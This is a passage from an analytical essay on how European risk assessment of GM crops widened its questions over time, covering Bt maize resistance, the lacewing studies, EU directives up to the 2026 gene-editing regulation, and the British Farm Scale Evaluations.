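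This is the study's clearest example of how an office's remit can keep a question from being asked, but there is little evidence of what caused the delay. Levidow's source for the exchange is a letter from the institute to the Agriculture Ministry, and he cites no case in which someone proposed a joint study and was turned down. The funding split is a plausible reason, but scientists outside government also treated the two populations separately and may not have thought of studying them together.

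### Whether a controllable weed is a harm

The belief that farmers could switch to another herbicide became harder to rely on, although nobody refuted it. Researchers grew oilseed rape plants tolerant to different herbicides side by side, and some of the offspring tolerated both herbicides. The likely substitute for glufosinate was glyphosate, which was itself coming under official criticism in the EU.

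The Scientific Committee on Plants held that tolerant volunteers were not an adverse effect, yet it recommended a code of practice for farmers and a monitoring programme for tolerant weeds. Levidow treats this as a contradiction, but it seems more like an acknowledgement of ignorance, since it is sensible to monitor for something you consider unlikely.

The bigger change was in what people counted as harm. As protests grew in 1997 and 1998, British conservation agencies called for a long moratorium, and even a biotechnology company told the UK government that a disadvantage to agriculture could be an environmental impact. In November 1997 the French government delayed signing the approval it had supported, citing new information about hybrids.

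French researchers had reported in Nature on 30 October that fertility also recovered when hybrids with wild radish crossed back with the weed. The reversal came within weeks of this report but also during the protests, so its timing is consistent with both learning and value conflict. The Danish result is more informative because it had been in print for twenty months, and for most of that time the French government had not reversed its position.

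### Bt maize and the inheritance of resistance

*Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, is a bacterium that makes a protein poisonous to certain insects. Growers, including organic ones, have sprayed it on crops for decades. In 1994 Ciba-Geigy, which later became part of Novartis, applied to sell maize with a Bt gene. The plant would produce the protein itself, protecting it from the European corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels into the stalk.

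Sprayed Bt does not last long on a leaf, but the maize makes the toxin continuously. Constant exposure favours insects that can tolerate the toxin, so Austria and others worried that resistant pests would make the sprays useless too. The Commission approved the maize in January 1997, declaring that resistance "cannot be considered an adverse environmental effect" because farmers would still have other ways to control the insects. These were mostly chemical insecticides, which organic farmers avoid.

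Under pressure, companies committed more firmly to delaying resistance with the *high-dose/refuge strategy*, which depends on how insects inherit resistance. Each insect has two copies of the relevant gene, one from each parent. If 1 copy in 1,000 is resistant, about 1 insect in a million has two resistant copies, and about 2 in 1,000 have one.

1. The maize makes so much toxin that it kills every insect except those with two resistant copies, so about 1 in a million survives.
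2. Farmers plant some ordinary maize nearby, the refuge, where large numbers of susceptible insects live.
3. A survivor almost certainly mates with an insect from the refuge. Their offspring have one resistant copy each, and the maize kills them.

The strategy assumes that resistance is *semi-recessive*, meaning that a single copy of the resistance gene gives only slight protection. If resistance were dominant, one copy would be enough for an insect to survive. About 2 insects in 1,000 would then survive, some 2,000 times as many as under the strategy's assumption, and the maize would no longer reliably kill the offspring they produced with refuge insects.

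In 1999 US entomologists reported in Science that corn borers may not always inherit resistance as a semi-recessive trait. They had used a commercial Bt product rather than the maize, so the result put the assumption in doubt without showing that refuges would fail. The high dose was also uncertain. Ciba-Geigy acknowledged that toxin levels fell late in the season, when a second generation of larvae attacks maize in southern France. A fallback plan was to replace the Bt gene with another if resistance appeared, but researchers had found a single gene in another pest, the diamondback moth, that gave resistance to four Bt toxins.

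How resistance is inherited also affects monitoring. The simplest plan was to look for live insects in Bt fields, but those would mostly be insects with two copies of the resistance gene. By the time 1 insect in 10,000 has two copies, about 1 in 50 has a single copy. Critics therefore wanted entomologists to measure how susceptible the insects were to Bt before farmers planted the maize, and then to screen for partial resistance. According to Levidow, before any such results existed, the Scientific Committee on Plants judged Monsanto's plan for a similar maize adequate to delay resistance.

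### Two ways to test a lacewing

The green lacewing is an insect whose larvae eat crop pests. To find out whether Bt toxin would harm it, Monsanto and a contract laboratory coated moth eggs with the toxin in 1992 and fed the eggs to lacewing larvae for seven days. The larvae showed no ill effects. But lacewing larvae normally suck out the contents of an egg and leave the shell, so they may have swallowed very little toxin. The test was also much shorter than a lacewing generation, which takes about 30 days. Monsanto cited this unpublished study in its application, and according to Levidow nobody challenged the method at the time.

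The test followed the logic of pesticide testing, in which a chemical on a surface harms whatever touches or eats it. But a toxin inside a plant can also reach a predator through its prey. In *Effects of transgenic Bacillus thuringiensis corn-fed prey on mortality and development time* (1998), Hilbeck, Baumgartner and colleagues tested this pathway in Switzerland. They fed Bt maize to caterpillars of two species, including the corn borer, then fed the caterpillars to lacewing larvae. Of these lacewings, 62 per cent died before adulthood, compared with 37 per cent of those whose prey had eaten ordinary maize.

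The predators could have died from the toxin or from poor food, because a caterpillar dying of Bt may be less nutritious. To distinguish the two, Hilbeck and colleagues also used a second prey species, which Bt affects less. Predator mortality was similar with both prey, so they associated the deaths with the toxin, but they acknowledged that Bt might have harmed the second species in ways they had not noticed.

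Hilbeck, Moar and colleagues (1998) then ran a more direct test, reported in *Toxicity of Bacillus thuringiensis CrylAb Toxin to the Predator Chrysoperla carnea*. They put purified toxin into a liquid diet and sealed it in tiny paraffin spheres that larger larvae could pierce. Mortality was 57 per cent with the toxin and 30 per cent without.

Later experiments suggested that poor food, rather than the toxin, had harmed the lacewings. Dutton, Romeis and Bigler (2001) fed lacewings aphids, spider mites and caterpillars. Romeis, Meissle and colleagues (2014), in *The end of a myth*, a review of the lacewing research, report that the spider mites held about 3.5 times as much toxin as the caterpillars but did the lacewings no harm. Caterpillars that had eaten ordinary plants sprayed with Bt harmed lacewings just as much as caterpillars from Bt maize. In an experiment with Bt cotton, lacewings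 that ate caterpillars resistant to the toxin stayed healthy, even though they took in more of it than lacewings that ate susceptible caterpillars.

Together these results make a strong case that sick prey caused most of the harm. The direct tests are slightly less conclusive. Two later studies, both with Romeis as an author, found no effect from purified toxin, but the larvae received it, at a high dose, only on the first day of each larval stage. Franz Bigler co-authored both 1998 studies and the 2014 review, so at least one of the original researchers accepted the correction.

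The pathway was therefore worth testing, although the first answer was probably wrong about the cause. Whether lacewings become scarcer in maize fields is a separate question that requires field data.

### Unequal scrutiny

The Swiss feeding study met strong criticism. A Novartis employee said that its conditions were very different from those in a field, where lacewings mainly eat aphids. Aphids feed on the plant's sap, and at the time nobody reliably knew how much toxin the sap contained. Researchers later found that aphids on Bt maize take up little or none, so this criticism was sound. Members of the Scientific Committee on Plants also objected that 37 per cent of the control insects had died, which suggests a problem with the insects or their diet.

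Levidow accuses the committee of double standards because it did not apply the same criticisms to studies that found no harm. His best example is the coated-egg test, which was shorter and arguably less realistic than the Swiss study, and could not have detected any harm if the larvae swallowed no toxin.

His other example is weaker. He says that control insects died at an even higher rate in work that had found no harm, but the experiment he cites tested a different Bt toxin on a ladybird, and he does not say that the committee relied on it. He also draws on a critical review of the safety tests by what he calls a scientific consultancy group, and he discloses only in the notes that Greenpeace commissioned the review. He mentions that its lead author, Angelika Hilbeck, had worked on beneficial predators, but readers learn only from the notes that she also led the disputed Swiss study.

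Some extra scrutiny of studies that found harm was reasonable, because field surveys had found no fewer beneficial insects in Bt maize. But while a flawed study that finds harm attracts follow-up work, which largely corrected the one in this case, nobody has a reason to repeat a study that finds no harm, so its flaws can remain in an application for years.

The dispute continued over another insect, the two-spotted ladybird. Hilbeck, Meier and Trtikova (2012), in *Underlying reasons of the controversy over adverse effects of Bt toxins*, complained of "asymmetrical levels of scrutiny" in both the ladybird and lacewing cases. In *Putative effects of Cry1Ab to larvae of Adalia bipunctata* (2012), the researchers who had found no harm to ladybirds defended their study's design against Hilbeck's claim that it could not have detected harm. Each side was defending its own experiments, so neither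 is a very good judge of whether the scrutiny was fair.

### The comparator

After the Swiss study, the Scientific Committee on Plants changed its wording. It had earlier identified no risk to non-target plant-eating insects from Monsanto's maize. It now said that any harm from a later Bt maize to insects and their relatives would be less than the harm from conventional insecticides. As Levidow points out, farmers sprayed few maize fields with insecticide, so this was an unusually lenient comparison.

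Suppose farmers spray 10 fields out of 100, and spraying kills half the lacewings in a field, while Bt maize would kill a tenth. In a sprayed field, switching to Bt maize would cut lacewing deaths by four-fifths. But if all 100 fields switched, total deaths would double, from the equivalent of 5 fields' lacewings to 10, because the maize would also kill lacewings in the 90 unsprayed fields.

The numbers above are invented, but the pattern was real in the United States. In *Unsound Science?*, a conference paper on American and European regulation, Levidow (2001) reports that US farmers had sprayed insecticide on only 5 to 10 per cent of their maize fields, while Bt maize spread to between a third and a half of all their maize fields. The EPA first compared Bt maize with sprayed maize and later accepted a comparison with unsprayed maize.

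The choice of comparator also affected which facts seemed worth collecting. It hardly matters whether resistance to Bt is dominant or semi-recessive if chemical sprays are an acceptable replacement, or whether hybrids are fertile if another herbicide can acceptably replace glufosinate. Organic farmers have no such replacements, so Austria had reason to ask questions that looked pointless to regulators in London and Paris. The claim that hidden assumptions delay the recognition of new risks is most convincing here, because a judgement about acceptable farming took the place of several experiments that researchers could have done earlier.

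### The questions before and after

Levidow set out the changes in a table, given here in plainer words.

| Issue | Earlier approach | Later approach |
|---|---|---|
| **Bt resistance: replacing the toxin** | find other Bt genes to use if resistance appears | test whether pests can resist several Bt toxins at once |
| **Bt resistance: inheritance** | plan as if resistance is semi-recessive | test whether it is semi-recessive or dominant |
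| **Bt resistance: monitoring** | look for surviving insects | measure susceptibility beforehand and screen for higher resistance |
| **Harm to other insects: source of toxin** | test toxin made by microbes | test toxin in the form the plant makes |
| **Harm to other insects: pathway** | test direct harm, as with a pesticide | test plant, prey and predator together |
| **Tolerant weeds: gene flow** | study volunteers and feral plants separately | study movement between them |
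| **Tolerant weeds: hybrids** | cite first-generation hybrids and back-crosses with the crop | also test back-crosses with the weed |
| **Tolerant weeds: persistence** | cite the cost of tolerance in familiar plants | test for a cost in the GM crop |

Researchers examined more pathways and conditions over time, but the categories of harm stayed the same. A 1986 report on the risks of biotechnology had already mentioned pest resistance and herbicide resistance, by analogy with older farm products, so Stanford's idea of unconceived alternatives explains little here.

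### How much weight the study can bear

The dated applications, decisions and committee opinions are the strongest evidence, because anyone can check what officials claimed and when. The interviews record things that nobody writes down, such as the remark about controllable weeds. But the interviewees were regulators, advisers and company staff, not farmers or campaigners, and Levidow quotes only a handful of them.

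He is less convincing on why people believed what they did. He often writes that a judgement was "implicitly" about the future of farming, which may be true but is his inference. His own dates don't fully support his conclusion that value conflicts made scientific uncertainty more important, rather than the reverse. Danish researchers published their finding on fertility before the main protests, and some regulators had raised the issue even earlier.

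Levidow also has a standpoint. The abstract of his later paper, *Precautionary risk assessment of Bt maize*, says that the slogan "sound science" hides value judgements, while precaution can challenge them and make them more transparent. His mistakes tend to favour that view. He calls a growth-room experiment a field test, which makes the challenge to official advice look stronger. *Unsound Science?* says that the Swiss lacewings ate aphids, when they ate caterpillars, and this error removes the critics' best objection. These mistakes do not affect the main chronology, but his descriptions of experiments need checking against the originals.

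Levidow's American material partly tests whether learning alone explains the new questions, because regulators in the US and Europe could read the same research. Both eventually asked about resistance and harm to other insects. But the EPA attached monitoring conditions to Bt maize in 1995 and 1996, before the EU approved Bt maize without them. Levidow also describes a European dispute about harm to lacewings and an American one about harm to the monarch butterfly, which has a special place in American popular culture. Research made each question possible, but politics seems to have strongly influenced which questions officials took up and when.

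Two crops cannot show how common such changes are. Levidow chose fiercely disputed products, for which critics were searching for weak assumptions and governments needed reasons to wait. He did not look for questions that regulators dropped, or follow a crop that was approved without controversy. A study of a dozen ordinary approvals from the same years would better show how often the first list of questions is good enough.

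## How European law and guidance on GM crops redrew the official scope

The European Union began revising its law on approving GM crops while officials were still arguing over the oilseed rape and the maize. It has changed the rules several times since, and up to 2018 lawmakers mostly added questions to the risk assessment. But in June 2026 they passed a regulation that will exempt many gene-edited plants from GM risk assessment, which counts against the claim that assessments keep widening their questions.

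### The 1990 and 2001 directives

The 1990 Directive 90/220/EEC defined environmental risk assessment in one line, as evaluating the risks to human health and the environment from releasing GM organisms. Companies had to supply extensive technical information, but the definition did not specify how far along a chain of events or how many years ahead assessors should look. UK regulators could therefore treat a herbicide-tolerant weed as a problem for farmers rather than an environmental risk.

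The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) replaced Directive 90/220/EEC. Assessors now have to cover direct and indirect effects, whether immediate or delayed, as defined in Annex II. A direct effect comes from the GM organism itself. An indirect effect works through a chain of events, such as gene transfer or a change in how people use or manage the crop. A delayed effect appears later, perhaps after the release has ended. Assessors also have to analyse cumulative long-term effects, meaning the combined effects of many approvals on things such as wildlife, soil fertility and the food chain.

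Suppose that farmers who sow a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape kill more of their weeds, so that fewer weeds set seed and small birds go hungry in winter. Under the 2001 wording, this is an indirect effect of the crop, and probably a delayed one, because it follows from a change in management rather than from the plant itself. If five approved crops each removed a little of the birds' food, the total loss would be a cumulative effect.

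Companies also have to monitor a crop after it goes on sale, including for unforeseen effects, and first approvals last only for a fixed period. The monitoring requirement is the closest thing in the directive to an acknowledgement of ignorance, because monitoring might find a harm that nobody named in advance.

The lawmakers' definitions, however, left it to later guidance to settle how far assessors can and should take indirect effects into account. A regulator who wanted to stop after the first link in the chain could still claim to be following the law.

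### The guidance of 2002

The guidance notes on the annex in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 July 2002* (2002) cover much that was disputed in the 1990s. One of their examples of a delayed effect is a hybrid of the crop's wild relatives that becomes invasive. They list multiple herbicide resistance as a subject for long-term research. The notes include "multitrophic interactions" among the effects to be assessed. These are effects that pass from plant to prey to predator, as in the Swiss lacewing experiments. The notes also list farm practices that a new crop might change, including crop rotation, the type and dose of herbicide, the use of Bt as a biological control, and organic farming.

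The notes also call for a baseline, which describes the environment and its normal variation before the crop arrives. Without one, a fall in lacewing numbers after approval could reflect either harm from the crop or an ordinary bad year.

The notes are tentative about background assumptions. Companies must describe the uncertainty of each risk, "possibly including" a record of the assumptions they made.

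### From a ministers' request to binding rules

On 4 December 2008 the Council, in which national ministers sit, called for stronger environmental assessment, above all of long-term effects. EFSA adopted revised guidance at the Commission's request in October 2010, but it was not binding. In 2015 the EU passed a directive that let member states ban GM cultivation on their own territory and gave the Commission until 3 April 2017 to build EFSA's guidance into the law. The Commission did so eleven months late, in *Commission Directive (EU) 2018/350* (2018). Governments then had until 29 September 2019, nearly eleven years after the ministers' request, to put it into national law.

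The 2001 annex had nine points on GM plants and the amended directive has seven areas of risk, but the scope, if anything, grew. The amended directive merged three of the old points, on persistence, selective advantage and gene transfer between plants, into one area, and combined the points on human and animal health into another. It also gave gene transfer from plants to microbes its own heading.

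Four of the additions matter most for hidden assumptions.

- Companies must look for unintended changes in the plant as well as the intended one.
- If a plant combines several genetic modifications, they must check whether the effects add up, reinforce each other or cancel out.
- They must state, where possible, how small an effect each study was designed to detect. A field trial with four plots might reveal a halving of the beetle population but miss a fall of a fifth, so a report of "no significant effect" means little without this figure.
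- To sell a crop, they must explain the assumptions behind their assessment. The record that was only "possibly" part of the file in 2002 is now compulsory, though of course nobody can write down an assumption they have not noticed.

The change matters less for long-term effects than it appears to. The Commission copied the considerations almost word for word from its own 2002 notes. A company that identifies a possible long-term harm must assess it by desk study, using past experience, existing data or mathematical models. This is understandable, since nobody can run a twenty-year experiment before approving a seed, but a desk study of a new pathway will depend heavily on background assumptions.

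The 2018 directive also moved the risk from spraying herbicide on a tolerant crop out of the GM assessment. According to its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give reasons for a law, national authorities assess that risk under pesticide law. Changes in farm management remain on the GM list. In principle the two procedures together cover everything, but an effect that depends on both the crop and the spray could fall between them, much as the exchange between volunteer and feral rape plants fell between two British ministries.

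| Text | Questions added | Questions removed or moved |
|---|---|---|
| **Directive 90/220/EEC (1990)** | risk to health and the environment from a release | (starting point) |
| **Directive 2001/18/EC** | indirect, delayed and cumulative long-term effects; changes in use or management; monitoring for unforeseen effects | none apparent; older mutation-breeding methods stay exempt |
| **Guidance notes (2002)** | baselines; particular farm practices; multiple herbicide resistance; effects through several levels of the food chain | none apparent |
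| **Council conclusions (2008)** | a request for more attention to long-term effects | none apparent |
| **EFSA guidance (2010)** | seven areas of risk; problem formulation as the opening step | none with legal force |
| **Directive (EU) 2018/350** | unintended changes; combined modifications; gene transfer to microbes as a separate area; an explanation of assumptions | risks of the herbicide itself, left to pesticide law |

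### Comparison with a familiar plant

Assessors begin by comparing the GM crop with the conventional plant it came from. The approach draws heavily on *substantial equivalence*, an idea the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, set out for food in 1993. If a new food closely resembles a familiar one, assessors can treat it as equally safe apart from the differences they find. For a GM maize, they might measure protein, oils, vitamins and natural toxins, find that only the protein from the added gene is new, and concentrate on testing it.

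Comparing a GM food with an existing one saves a lot of unnecessary work, but it finds differences only in what somebody chose to measure. Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer complained in Nature in 1999 that nobody had defined how similar the two had to be to count as "substantially equivalent". The European Commission's 2002 guidance notes mention the term in passing, in a warning to choose proper controls. In 2003 the EU ended a simplified procedure that let companies sell a GM food after notifying officials that it was substantially equivalent to an existing one.

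For environmental effects, the 2001 annex calls for comparing both the organisms and their use "under corresponding situations". This still leaves some choice of comparator, since a company could compare Bt maize with either sprayed or unsprayed conventional maize.

### What problem formulation does

Since 2018, European law has required risk assessments of GM crops to begin with problem formulation, which replaced a looser instruction to identify harmful characteristics. The following example shows how this step might work for Bt maize.

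1. Compare the crop with ordinary maize. The new plant makes an insect toxin.
2. List possible harms. Predators of the pest might die.
3. Choose an *assessment endpoint*, the thing to protect, such as the number of lacewings in maize fields.
4. Describe the pathway. Lacewing larvae eat caterpillars that have eaten the maize.
5. Form a hypothesis that a test could refute, for example that larvae fed such caterpillars survive as well as other larvae.
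6. Record what remains uncertain.

The choice of endpoint can also remove questions, because assessors pursue only the harms that could affect an endpoint. If the endpoint were the maize harvest, dead lacewings would matter only if pests then ate more maize. The company applying for approval carries out the assessment, so it chooses the endpoints first, and officials then review its choice.

In *Towards a More Open Debate about Values in Decision-Making on Agricultural Biotechnology* (2014), Yann Devos, Olivier Sanvido, Joyce Tait and Alan Raybould argued that people often present disagreements about values as scientific uncertainty. More studies of hybrids will not resolve a disagreement between two governments about whether a controllable weed is a harm. The four wanted policymakers to define environmental harm first, so that assessors could test for it, and to separate the studies needed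 for a decision from general ecological research. By then Devos worked at EFSA and Raybould at Syngenta, which sells GM seed.

Their diagnosis fits the oilseed rape dispute well. The remedy has a drawback, though, because studies that looked like general ecology sometimes turned out to matter. Jørgensen's work on hybrids started before most governments had decided that tolerant weeds were a harm worth discussing. If assessors had fixed the endpoints in 1994 and funded only relevant research, they would have had even less reason to study hybrids.

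Angelika Hilbeck, Hartmut Meyer, Brian Wynne and Erik Millstone reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *GMO Regulations and Their Interpretation* (2020). They argued that the law was broad enough but that EFSA's guidance had kept practice narrower. Hilbeck, Wynne and Millstone had all criticized official assessments for two decades, so both sides had a stake in the argument.

EFSA's guidance on GM food and feed describes the comparison with a conventional plant as only the starting point of an assessment. That is a reasonable reply to the complaint that assessors stop at composition, since herbicide tolerance is itself a difference from the conventional plant, and assessors can trace its effects on spraying and weeds. Whether they do depends on the choice of endpoints. Legal texts alone can't show how often assessors traced such effects fully, but the rules do permit what Hilbeck and her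 co-authors describe, because the wording on indirect effects and the choice of endpoints is open.

Both groups think that value judgements enter before any test begins, so they agree on more than their conclusions suggest. They differ over how to treat a possible harm that policymakers have not yet decided to care about. Devos and his colleagues' approach would leave it out of the assessment until policymakers decide that it matters. That seems right for a decision about a single product, provided that someone else is still funding ecological research.

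### The 2026 regulation on gene-edited plants

The 2001 directive exempted plants bred by mutagenesis, in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, because these methods had a long safety record. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover newer methods of mutagenesis. A 2021 Commission study found the GM rules unfit for some gene-edited plants, and the Commission proposed new rules in 2023.

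The European Parliament approved the new rules by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on Plants Obtained by Certain New Genomic Techniques and Their Products* (2026) is dated 17 June and appeared in the Official Journal on 26 June, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026). It has been in force since 16 July, but the European Commission says it will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, these plants remain under the existing GM rules.

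The regulation covers *targeted mutagenesis*, which changes DNA at a chosen place, and *cisgenesis*, which inserts DNA that breeders could already obtain by crossing. Plants with genes from unrelated organisms, such as Bt maize, stay under the old rules. A plant belongs to category 1, and is exempt from the GM rules, if it meets these conditions.

- In targeted mutagenesis, each edit replaces or inserts at most 20 letters of DNA, or deletes any number, with no more than three edits in any stretch that codes for a protein.
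- In cisgenesis, developers may insert or swap in continuous DNA from the breeders' gene pool, or invert or move the plant's own DNA. The result must not interrupt an existing gene, unless the combination already occurs in that gene pool.
- The plant has at most 20 changes per basic set of chromosomes. Bread wheat, which has six sets, may therefore have three times as many changes as barley, which has two.

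Developers must also give evidence linking the changes to the intended trait. They don't have to study the plant's effects on insects, weeds or soil, and GM monitoring isn't required afterwards. Other controls remain, including seed labels, a public database, a ban on use in organic farming, and the ordinary laws on food, seed and nature conservation. A food whose composition has changed significantly may still need assessment as a novel food.

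Lawmakers excluded plants from category 1, however small the edit, if they were intended to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticidal substance. These were the traits of the oilseed rape and the maize. The recitals give resistant weeds, heavier spraying and harm to beneficial insects as the reasons. They add that poor use of herbicide-tolerant crops can cause resistant weeds whatever the breeding technique. By that reasoning, conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant crops should face the same questions, which they currently do not.

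All other plants that the regulation covers go into category 2. They still need a risk assessment, but assessors may adapt the amount of data to the plant and ask for studies of particular hazards only where a risk hypothesis requires them. Authorities can waive the environmental monitoring required since 2001 if they justify it. The first approval is still temporary, as under the 2001 rules, but an approval normally has no end date after its first renewal.

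The regulation also adds some questions about policy as a whole, rather than about individual products before their sale. The Commission and member states must monitor the environmental, economic and social effects of the new traits, and the Commission must assess how patents affect farmers and breeders. Many objections from organic and seed groups were about patents and control of seed, which a list of ecological risks would not have covered.

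### Does equivalent DNA mean equivalent risk?

The exemption depends on the inference that if a plant's genetic changes could also arise in nature or through conventional breeding, its risks are comparable to those of a conventional plant. This inference is close to substantial equivalence, but it now determines whether an assessment happens at all.

In its 2023 analysis of the proposal, ANSES, the French food safety agency, questioned the scientific basis of the limits on the size and number of genetic changes, and wanted regulators to consider possible risks from category 1 plants. EFSA replied in 2024 that plants with these types and numbers of changes already exist through spontaneous mutation or random mutagenesis. It found no additional hazards compared with conventional breeding, and held that treating category 1 plants as equivalent to conventionally bred plants was scientifically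 justified.

EFSA makes a good argument from consistency. Breeders may scatter mutations across a genome with radiation and sell the result without a GM assessment, so it would be odd to demand more of someone who makes one of the same mutations on purpose. But showing that each type of change occurs somewhere does not show that every permitted combination does. Suppose that radiation disables a given copy of a gene in 1 plant in 1,000. If the events are independent, the chance of disabling all six copies in one wheat plant is 1 in 10¹⁸, while gene editing can target all six at once. Breeders could also produce such a plant by crossing separate mutants, given enough years, but it is much less likely that anyone has grown it before.

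Most unfamiliar combinations will probably be harmless. But assessors can learn little about a trait's effects by counting edits, because one deletion can change a plant more than nineteen others combined. The critics therefore have a fair case for some check on traits, though not obviously for the full GM procedure.

Other specialists think lawmakers exempted too little. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, a review Catherine Regnault-Roger, Michel Thibier and Mario Pezzotti completed after the vote, lists the exclusions from category 1 among the reform's remaining limitations, along with the lack of a similar route for farm animals and microorganisms.

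### England and Norway

England made a similar change before the EU did. *The NGT Plant Protection Landscape* (Reddie & Grose, 2026) lists the corresponding British legislation as the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 and regulations of 2025. The Act exempts plants from the GM regime in England if their genetic changes could have arisen naturally or through traditional breeding. It also covers vertebrate animals, but the 2025 regulations put it into effect only for plants. Unlike the EU, England did not exclude herbicide-tolerant plants as a class from the exemption.

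This difference could also lead regulators in Northern Ireland and England to ask different questions about the same edited plant. The *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) from Defra, the British farming ministry, treats the EU regulation as falling within the Windsor Framework, the agreement under which some EU law applies in Northern Ireland.

Norway went furthest in the other direction. Its Gene Technology Act of 1993 requires officials deciding on a release to give considerable weight to whether it benefits society and promotes sustainable development, as well as to health and environmental harm. A Norwegian official can ask whether anyone needs a new herbicide-tolerant crop, a question outside an EU assessor's remit. The 2001 directive mentions ethics and socioeconomic effects, but mostly as topics for consultations and for the Commission's later reports on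 GM crops in general.

The Norwegian scope is attractive because a small risk is easier to accept for a large benefit. But it also gives officials much more room to refuse a product they dislike, because there is no agreed measure of benefit to society. Norway's example shows that the EU could have set a wider scope than it ever did.

### Learning or value conflict

In *The Interplay between Societal Concerns and the Regulatory Frame on GM Crops in the European Union* (2006), Devos and three other colleagues traced the European changes to public contestation. They argued that officials kept revising the rules to slow the loss of public and market confidence. The 2001 directive's provisions on public consultation, labelling and traceability, and its references to ethics, fit this account because none of them required a discovery about plants. The timing fits less well, because on 10 December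 1996, before the protests of 1997 and 1998, the Commission adopted the review that led to the directive. Contestation may therefore explain much of what the directive contained, but not why the revision began.

Learning better explains the technical additions. Researchers had found plants that tolerated two herbicides, and the 2002 notes then listed multiple resistance as a subject for research. The 2018 recitals likewise cite technical progress and experience with earlier assessments. However, recitals give the reasons that lawmakers chose to publish, and technical progress is easier to cite than a dispute. The 2015 directive legally required the 2018 changes, and it was mainly a political compromise about who could ban GM crops.

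The differences between countries point more clearly to a conflict over values. English, Norwegian and EU officials have access to the same journals, but they ask different questions about herbicide tolerance and social benefit.

Lawmakers cited evidence of safety when they dropped questions in the 2026 regulation, but learning from such evidence does not seem to fully explain their choices. For plants with genes from unrelated organisms, they wrote that there was no indication that the current requirements needed adapting. One of these plants, Bt maize, has been on the market for about thirty years, far longer than any gene-edited wheat. If a record of safe use were enough to shorten the list, Bt maize should have been among the first crops to face fewer questions.

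## Field evidence on which of the new questions mattered

Farmers have grown GM crops commercially for about thirty years, long enough for researchers to investigate some of the questions that European officials first left out of risk assessments and later added. Researchers found large effects for some of these questions and almost none for others. The best single body of evidence comes from Britain, where the government paid for trials of herbicide-tolerant crops before deciding whether farmers could grow them commercially.

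### The Farm Scale Evaluations

*Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops*, by Squire, one of the trial scientists, explains why conservationists were worried about the break crops that farmers grow between cereals. Few broadleaved weeds survive among cereals, so a break crop such as oilseed rape probably gives them their last general chance to set seed. Insects and birds live on the weeds and their seeds. If farmers could spray the break crop with a herbicide that kills almost every other plant, the weeds would lose that chance.

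Researchers tested this in 266 fields. These included 68 fields of maize, 67 of spring oilseed rape, 66 of beet and 65 of winter oilseed rape, according to *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*, which reuses the data. The researchers split each field in half and randomly chose which half would get the GM crop. Because the two halves had the same weather and much the same soil and history, comparing them was more informative than comparing two farms. The team's statisticians had calculated that they needed 60 to 75 fields per crop to distinguish an effect from ordinary variation.

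Farmers grew the GM crop for one year (between 2000 and 2002 for the spring crops) and then went back to ordinary crops. Firbank, Rothery and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant cropping systems on weed seedbanks*, counted the weed seeds in the soil over the next two years. They divided the count on the GM half of each field by the count on the conventional half, so a ratio of 0.8 means a fifth fewer seeds after the GM crop. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are in brackets.

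| | Before sowing | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spring oilseed rape** | 0.99 (0.77–1.28) | 0.78 (0.66–0.94) | 0.80 (0.67–0.95) |
| **Beet** | 0.89 (0.76–1.05) | 0.79 (0.67–0.92) | 0.95 (0.81–1.11) |
| **Maize** | 1.11 (0.97–1.28) | 1.23 (1.00–1.50) | 1.33 (1.06–1.68) |

The rape result is the most convincing, because both halves started with about 2,050 seeds per square metre. A year later, the conventional halves had about 3,070 and the GM halves about 2,400. In beet and maize, the halves differed slightly by chance at the start. Dividing by the starting ratio reduces the first-year loss in beet from 21 to about 11 per cent, and the second-year gain in maize from 33 to about 20 per cent. This correction is rough, because the researchers could not sample every field each year.

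An earlier analysis, *Weeds in fields with contrasting conventional and genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* (Heard, Hawes and colleagues, 2003), was much less conclusive about these lasting effects, possibly because fewer samples were available. The results for single weed species call for more caution. Firbank and colleagues compared 12 species in three crops before sowing, and three of the 36 comparisons were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two false positives.

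The insects mostly changed less than the weeds. In *Invertebrate responses to the management of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant and conventional spring crops*, Haughton, Champion and colleagues (2003) found that most broad groups did not respond to the difference in weed control. But there were fewer butterflies in GM beet and GM spring rape, and fewer bees and true bugs in GM beet. Springtails, which eat rotting plants, were more common in all three GM crops. Haughton and colleagues did not claim that bee populations had fallen, because the bees may only have been feeding elsewhere. Nobody measured the effect on birds directly, but according to The Nature Institute, the trial scientists predicted from the seed counts that GM beet would take away important food from seed-eating birds.

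These effects were also smaller than some differences that nobody regulates. In *Responses of plants and invertebrate trophic groups to contrasting herbicide regimes* (Hawes, Haughton and colleagues, 2003), the numbers of invertebrates in some groups differed up to tenfold between crop species. Switching from one conventional crop to another may therefore affect insects more than switching to the GM version of the same crop.

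### Why maize went the other way

The results depended on when farmers sprayed. In conventional beet and spring rape, they applied most of the herbicide around sowing. This killed the first flush of weeds, but later ones grew under the crop and set seed. Farmers could spray the GM crops later without harming them, and this later spraying killed those weeds too.

Farmers Weekly's *Final GM crop trial shows wildlife gap* reports that the GM halves of winter rape fields had three times as many grass weeds as the conventional halves. David Bohan, one of the researchers, explained that late glufosinate controlled grasses less well than the earlier sprays on the conventional halves.

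Conventional maize was nearly free of weeds because about three-quarters of the farmers in the maize trial used atrazine, a persistent and very effective herbicide. GM maize looked good for wildlife because conventional maize was so bad. While people were still discussing the results, the EU decided to withdraw atrazine, which meant farmers would no longer be able to grow conventional maize that way. The trial scientists predicted that the ban would reduce the advantage of GM maize but not eliminate it.

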